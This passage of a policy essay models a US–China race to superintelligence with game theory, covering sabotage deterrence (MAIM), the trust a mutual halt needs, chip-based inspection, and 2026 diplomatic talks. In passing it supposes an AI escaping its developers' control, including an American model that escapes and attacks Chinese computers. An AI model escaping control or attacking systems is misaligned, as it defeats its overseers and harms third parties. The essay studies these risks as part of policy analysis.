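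If losing to a safe winner were worth −5 instead of −1, the attacker would accept up to a 29% chance of war. The fear of losing doesn't affect whether a player gains by breaking a mutual halt, but it gives the other player a much stronger reason to punish them for it.

It also gives the other player a reason to build its own superintelligence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that China would be inclined to race as well as threaten sabotage if it believed the United States was about to dominate the world. In the running example, joining the race is worth −0.45 at a 5% risk. Even with no danger of war, sabotage is better than racing only if it has at least a 68% chance of success.

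*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that a superpower would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and American or Chinese leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself rapidly.

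Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Israel has also bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria. But none of these countries had nuclear weapons, so the attackers were in much less danger than a country attacking China or the United States would be.

Attacks on data centres now also have a precedent. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune (2026) reported that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month.

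Iran's strikes show that drones can damage commercial data centres and disrupt the services that depend on them, but not that a state would start a war to stop a superintelligence project. Iran was already at war, and the buildings it hit provided cloud computing to banks and other businesses in countries without nuclear weapons.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage under MAIM |
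|---|---|---|
| When the rival acts | After an attack | Before the builder finishes |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project is too dangerous |
| What keeps the threat credible | Weapons that can survive an attack | Data centres that can't |
| How it could lead to nuclear war | A false warning, or a crisis that gets out of hand | The builder retaliates for an attack on its territory |

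Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. Under MAD, neither superpower could expect to launch a first strike and escape retaliation, so both had a reason to wait, whereas under MAIM both have to be ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this kind of comparison unhelpful. They say they used MAD to explain the idea, and that their argument depends on the particular features of AI. MAIM needs no retaliation, and it has to last only some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They also think it doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who sabotaged its project, since the risk of sabotage is a deterrent either way.

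The builder's decision depends on s and k, not on who does the damage. But after an attack, it matters a great deal who did it. A government whose training run has failed for no clear reason might blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary software fault for an attack.

Putting missiles in submarines made a nuclear first strike less attractive, but under MAIM, making a superintelligence project safe from attack would remove the main reason not to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that would alarm rivals. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

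Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum like the idea that deterrence would slow both sides down, but worry that better security could stop covert sabotage and cyberattacks from working. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. In the model, a rival that is less able to stop a project has to threaten something worse. If better security cut the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 20%, the rival would have to raise the penalty for failure from 0.5 to 2 to deter a builder who saw a 5% risk of losing control.

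### Watching a rival without its consent

A rival can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Agreed inspections could help, but a state that has to rely on spying may see very little. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks the difficulty of observing rival projects is the greatest weakness of MAIM.

Spies and satellites can most easily count chips and data centres, but the count doesn't show how good the algorithms are. A stockpile of chips might be for a superintelligence project or for a national cloud computing service. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and equipment than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Several companies might also be working on superintelligence at once,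 each at many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen developers of frontier models in the United States alone.

Chinese spies probably have an easier job than American ones, because American companies have been careless about security and an authoritarian government can watch its own people more closely. American analysts can learn something from the models Chinese companies publish. But a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its best work and to spread false information to look further behind than it is.

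Spying also helps the spy's side catch up. A spy who can report how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal some of the methods too, so the rival may treat the spying itself as an attack. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some spying on each other's weapons. It isn't clear that they would tolerate spying that could make them lose the race to superintelligence.

A state that misses a rival's project may end up at the rival's mercy, and one that sees a project where there is none may start a war for nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence, and that spies raise the alarm 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. Only one alarm in three would then be correct. An attack with an even chance of success would be worth 0.23, compared with 0.70 for a player who was sure its rival was building. It would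 be too dangerous if it carried more than about a 2.6% chance of nuclear war.

False alarms also make the threat less effective, because a state gains less by halting if its rival might attack it anyway. Suppose a state that builds has a 60% chance of losing its project to sabotage, which would lower its payoff by 0.5. At a 5% risk of losing control, building alone is worth −0.10 and halting is worth 0, so the state should keep to the halt. But if a state that halts has a 20% chance of suffering the same attack by mistake, halting is also worth −0.10, and the threat no longer gives the state a reason to halt.

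In spring 2026 the American military came close to acting on false intelligence about China, according to a CNN report retold in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command used a language model to write a report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A boarding party can at least search a ship for parts, but a government that bombed a data centre by mistake might never find out whether the project had been dangerous.

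Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would help, because states vulnerable to each other's sabotage have a reason to accept inspections. They also point out that developing frontier AI still takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

The last point partly answers the DeepSeek example. R1 showed that a company could roughly match the best American models for less money, but it didn't show that a company could overtake them without a large data centre. Still, each improvement in algorithms shrinks the project that spies have to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI could help with inspections if development eventually needs less computing power. Arnold objects that such tools may arrive too late.

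### Where to draw the line

A threat can deter only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research needed to design their successors with no people involved. This could give one side a sudden lead or cause a loss of control.

Abecassis objects that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years, according to most projections. They add that if those projections are wrong, inspections could still help states agree on an earlier line with a larger margin of safety.

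Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with a vague line and clarify it through talks, or through minor sabotage as a warning.

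Vague threats can work, but in the blackout example everyone would notice if the lights went out. Similarly, in MIRI's Taiwan example of deterrence, the United States leaves it unclear how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but everyone would know if one had begun. With a recursion, a rival may be unable to tell whether the line has been crossed.

Even evaluators with inside help can find it hard to tell how close a company is to automating AI research. In November 2026, METR could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for such automation. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. A company could also hand research over to AI so gradually that its own managers couldn't say when people stopped being necessary.

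A vague red line may still deter a cautious government, which would stay well away from it. It does less to restrain a government that thinks its rival is bluffing, and the rival may have to attack to prove it isn't.

### Whether the threat would start a war

Rehman and colleagues feared that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Mazarr argued that neither superpower could destroy the hundreds of sites that matter to the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons.

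Timing makes this worse, because a state that finishes its superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack. Its rival therefore has to act early, when the evidence is weakest and the project could most easily turn out to be harmless. Arnold describes how the builder might decide to attack first because it expects an attack once its rival thinks the project is close to completion. Schelling's armed householder and burglar are in much the same position.

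Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. In their view, a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and sabotage is self-defence. A government that feared for its survival might attack whether or not anyone had written a doctrine. They argue that a known series of limited steps would be safer, because a government could protest, or damage a training run, before it considered missiles.

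This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a race would be peaceful without MAIM. But threats can make war more likely even if the conflict already exists. A government that has publicly promised to stop a rival's project will find it harder to back down, and its military will have spent years preparing the attack and looking for signs that it is needed. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is strongest if the alternative is an unrestrained race in which both sides hide their projects, and weaker if the alternative is a halt that both sides could keep for their own reasons, since mistaken sabotage could destroy the trust that such a halt depends on.

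Some RAND researchers would rather protect AI from attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their data centres in case either breaks the promise. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, and compare this to the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

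Mazarr's plan is sensible if superintelligence arrives in many small steps, as he expects, and no single step gives either side a decisive strategic advantage, because neither side would then have much reason to attack. But making projects harder to sabotage also makes it easier to build a superintelligence that escapes control. Mazarr includes work on controlling AI in his plan, which may be enough if progress is gradual. If progress is sudden, the rivals will have given up their best chance of stopping a reckless builder.

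### What governments did in 2026

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The agreement could make false alarms less dangerous. The dialogue's name overstates what was agreed, because Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term he dislikes, and the Chinese announcement refers simply to AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), from ABC News, reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

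Within a week, however, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes his position and the new accord with American companies. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each country should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still left unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

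A communication channel between the American and Chinese governments could help if an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, since the American government could explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. It would help less if one government suspected the other of being secretly close to superintelligence. The suspected government would deny it whether or not it was true, and its rival would know this.

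## How much assurance a mutual halt needs

Two governments can both want a mutual halt and still end up building superintelligence. In a stag hunt, each does better by halting only if it is confident enough that the other will halt too. How much confidence it needs depends on what it would lose by being wrong.

### The required confidence

Let q be the probability that the rival halts. As before, R is the payoff from a mutual halt, T from building alone, S from halting alone and P from both building. Halting is worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and building is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Halting is therefore better if

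q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S)

which can be rearranged as

q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

The right-hand side is the required confidence, which is how sure a player must be that its rival will halt for halting to be its own best choice. P − S is what a player loses by halting when its rival builds, and R − T is what it loses by building when its rival halts.

The table gives the required confidence in the running example, where winning is worth +1, losing −1 and loss of control −9, and in the game between two nuclear powers that can each strike or refrain.

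| Game | Cost of trusting wrongly (P − S) | Cost of distrusting wrongly (R − T) | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% risk of losing control | 0.89 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 20% risk | 0.80 | 1.00 | 44% |
| 50% risk | 0.50 | 4.00 | 11% |
| Nuclear strike | 1 | 2 | 33% |

A mutual halt becomes stable when the risk passes 10%, but just above that point it is very fragile. At 11%, a player loses almost nothing by breaking a halt that its rival is keeping, but loses a lot by halting alone. The confidence a player needs that its rival will halt falls to one half at a risk of about 18%, so above that a player with no idea what its rival will do should halt. At a risk of 50%, even a small chance that the rival will halt is enough to justify halting.

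The 33% confidence needed to refrain from a nuclear strike follows from Ellsberg's critical risk, since refraining was better as long as the chance of an enemy strike was below two-thirds. With these payoffs, a halt needs less trust than the nuclear peace once the risk of losing control is above 25%. The payoffs are invented, though, and a government that is more afraid of its rival needs more trust. If losing to a safe winner is worth −5 instead of −1, the required confidence rises to 96% when the risk of losing control is 11%, 71% when it is 20%, and 27% when it is 50%. Fear of losing can therefore prevent a halt even though it doesn't affect the risk threshold.

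*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that help AI companies cooperate on safety, and they closely match the terms of this formula. One is high trust (q). The others are large shared gains from cooperation (a high R), large shared losses if everybody defects (a low P), little to lose by cooperating alone (an S that isn't too bad) and little to gain by defecting alone (a low T). Any of the last four lowers the required confidence, so governments that don't trust each other can still try to change the payoffs.

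A halt is harder with more rivals, because it fails if any one of them builds. If a player needs to be 90% sure that nobody will build, and five rivals decide independently, it needs to be about 98% sure that each one won't.

### How good inspection has to be

Suppose inspectors visit a rival and find nothing. The more likely they were to find a secret project if there was one, the more reassuring this is. The next table shows what share of secret projects they must be able to detect for a clean report to give a player the confidence it needs, assuming they never raise a false alarm.

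| Confidence before the inspection | 11% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | None needed | None needed |
| 30% | 95% | 46% | None needed |
| 10% | 99% | 86% | 11% |

Two governments that agree the risk from building superintelligence is 50% hardly need inspectors, but if they think it is 11% and distrust each other, they need inspectors who catch almost every violation. Evidence of danger can therefore reduce the need for inspection, but only if both governments accept it. A government that believes the risk is 50% still has to worry about a rival that believes it is 5% and would gladly break the halt.

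Inspection can also limit the damage when trust is misplaced. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a secret project early enough for the other player to start its own and still have an even chance of winning. In the running example, this multiplies the required confidence by 1 − d. At an 11% risk, the confidence a player needs would fall from 90% to 45% if inspectors caught half of all secret projects in time, and to 18% if they caught four-fifths.

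Early warning also makes cheating less attractive. At a 5% risk, breaking a halt is worth 0.50 if nobody notices, but −0.45 if the rival joins in. A player therefore expects to lose by cheating if inspectors catch more than about 53% of secret projects in time, so a halt could be stable even though the risk is below the usual 10% threshold. But a player can restart quickly only if it keeps its chips and researchers ready, which would also help it to cheat.

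### A race with a slow option

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues is about a milder form of restraint than a halt. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each can go at a baseline pace or accelerate at the expense of safety. The country that finishes first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

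Suppose finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and a slow country has a 30% chance of beating a fast one.

| | Baseline | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6, 6 | 4.4 − c, 7.6 − c |
| Accelerate | 7.6 − c, 4.4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

If the rival goes slowly, accelerating raises a country's payoff from 6 to 7.6 − c. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if c is above 1.6, or in general if

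c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Here 0.5 − x is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating alone, and A − B is how much better winning is than losing. If c is below 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is above 1.6, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In the stag hunt, a country needs a confidence of 1.6/c that its rival will halt, which is 80% if c is 2 and 20% if c is 8.

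In this model, countries that cooperate still develop AGI, but more slowly. Somebody gets AGI whatever the countries choose, so a danger that came with any AGI, however carefully built, would lower all four payoffs equally and wouldn't change any country's decision. The model can help explain whether rivals would take care, but it can't be used to test Yampolskiy's advice that they shouldn't build at all.

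In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries lose c whenever either one accelerates, even if the slower one finishes first. A country whose rival accelerates can't avoid this penalty by going slowly, so it always does better by accelerating too. But they describe c as the penalty for developing a risky AGI, which suggests that neither country would lose it if a careful one won. If c were subtracted only when an accelerating country won, mutual restraint would be stable with c above about 2.3, and with c above about 5.3 a country should go slowly even if its rival accelerated.

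### Punishing a cheat while there is still time

Governments can revise their plans as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both knew which round would be the last, both would accelerate in it because neither could punish the other afterward. Since both would accelerate then anyway, neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. When nobody knows which round will be the last, the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation.

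They consider a strategy called grim trigger, in which both countries go slowly until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. If both countries earn the same from ordinary AI in the meantime whatever their pace, grim trigger sustains restraint when

c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, c only has to exceed 0.16 in the example, instead of 1.6. A country that cheats has just one round to benefit from its lead, but it starts a race in which both countries will lose c.

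This depends on the rival noticing quickly. If a country could hide its acceleration for ten rounds, AGI would have a 65% chance of arriving before the rival responded, and c would have to be above 1.04. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

Threatening to join the race no longer works once AGI has arrived, because the race is over. If the winner also has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can punish it in any other way either. The threat weakens before then, as a country that cheats becomes more likely to finish before its rival can react. With c at 1, restraint fails once the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is above 62.5%. Two countries could therefore cooperate for years and still race at the end, and if they foresaw this, they might start racing sooner. Askell and colleagues similarly argued that if AI develops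 very fast, companies may have so few chances to respond to each other that the game is almost one-shot.

Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that the countries earn more in the meantime if both go slowly than if both accelerate. That is a big condition, because faster progress brings better products sooner. If mutual acceleration earned each country 0.2 more per round, the gain would total 1.8 over the nine rounds expected before AGI. With c at 1, both would rather race, and the game would be deadlock.

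### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the United States and China might check on each other if both were willing to be inspected. They would start with chips, because few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Governments could start this immediately. Future chips might prove their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. But a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answers.

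Inspectors could know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could check it by rerunning some of that work on computers that both sides trusted. If the register accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little would be left for a large secret training run. Electricity use is easier to measure, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell training from other work by power consumption alone if the operator was trying to hide the training.

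They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could allow a group of, say, 128 chips to have fast connections with each other but only a very slow one to the outside. The group could still run a chatbot but would be little use for a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes limits like these, along with limits on how fast chips may calculate. Its drafters want people to keep access to existing AI services.

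Inspectors could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Interviews can reveal things that cameras would not, such as what a company's researchers are trying to build.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification. Several layers can be much better than one, because a secret project has to get past them all. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching the project, and they failed independently, the six together would have a 95% chance. In practice they would often fail together. A government that hid a stock of chips, for instance, would defeat the cameras, the register and the connection limits at once.

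### What they would miss

Inspectors can count chips, but they can't count the ideas that improve algorithms. If such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, a limit set at a tenth of the dangerous amount would stop being safe after a little over three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit without knowing exactly where the danger began.

Small sites are another problem. Companies that are free to train large models do it in a few huge data centres, but a government that was cheating could spread the work over many small ones. Scher and Thiergart's example of a site that might take part has 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

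Rules that ban training but allow people to use existing AI also leave room for AI systems to do AI research. Chips do the same kind of computation for this research as for answering questions. A country could therefore comply with every limit on training while thousands of copies of a permitted model looked for better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart recognize that inspectors may eventually have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

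Scher and Thiergart still think that countries could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they wanted to badly enough. Most of the methods they describe need years of further research, but inspectors with more physical access can often do without the missing technology. That is encouraging if both governments are determined to halt, but less so if they are barely persuaded, which is when they need the best inspection.

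Nuclear arms control could work with less assurance than a halt on superintelligence would need. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and under a 1987 treaty American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory. More importantly, failing to detect a small violation would have done little harm. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A side that hid another 50 would have had about 3% more and still couldn't have prevented retaliation.

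A halt is more like abolishing nuclear weapons than limiting them, because even a small violation could be decisive. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran may therefore be a better model than New START. It aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which would give other countries time to react if inspectors caught it cheating. Nuclear experts could estimate how long Iran would need from the number of centrifuges and the amount of uranium it had. Nobody can make a comparable estimate of how long a country with a given number of chips would need to build superintelligence.

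### When knowing more makes a race worse

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which several teams can each give up some safety to go faster. According to *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post that summarises their paper, they found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. More teams and more hostility between them can also increase the danger.

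In the running example, learning who is ahead could prevent a treaty. If the risk of losing control is 5%, two players who don't know who is ahead would both sign a treaty that prevented cheating, but a player who learned that it had an 80% chance of winning would refuse. If the risk is above 10%, even that player would prefer the treaty.

One reader of the post objected that the teams in the model choose a level of safety at the start and keep to it. A real company might become much more careful if its leaders believed that their next system could kill everyone. This is a good reason not to apply the result to every kind of information, since a company that might hurry on learning that a rival is close behind may stop if it learns that its own system is dangerous. Abraham and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as showing that changing what rivals know can promote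 cooperation.

In a mutual halt, each side mainly needs to know whether the other is complying. Learning about a rival's algorithms or its progress before the halt does less to build trust, and is more useful for winning a race if the halt fails. Agreed inspection has an advantage over spying because the two sides can design it to reveal as little as possible. For example, a chip that proves its location need only reveal roughly where it is, and a limit on connections between chips can rule out large training runs without anyone reading the code.

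### What the United States and China have agreed

China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed. The leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted. The two governments then announced the continuing dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents in separate statements. The next round was set for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

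CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement kept "AI". The difference would matter a great deal in a treaty that banned superintelligence but allowed other AI, though it hardly matters in a general discussion.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue between the US and China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)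 notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Sharing test methods could still make a later halt more likely. If both governments measured danger the same way and found a lot of it, each would have more reason to expect the other to stop. Sharing could also make a halt less likely, because two governments that ran the same weak tests might both conclude they had little to fear.

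Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without one (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be very hard to verify, because nobody watching a missile launch from outside can tell whether an officer thought carefully about the decision or just approved what a computer suggested.

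That same week, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Scher and Thiergart think export controls can make verification easier, because they leave fewer governments with large numbers of chips. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track a second supply chain, which they can do only with China's help.

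Neither Trump nor Xi, who are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, has proposed a halt, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this would expect to lose a great deal by halting alone, so it would need to be very sure that China would halt too before agreeing.
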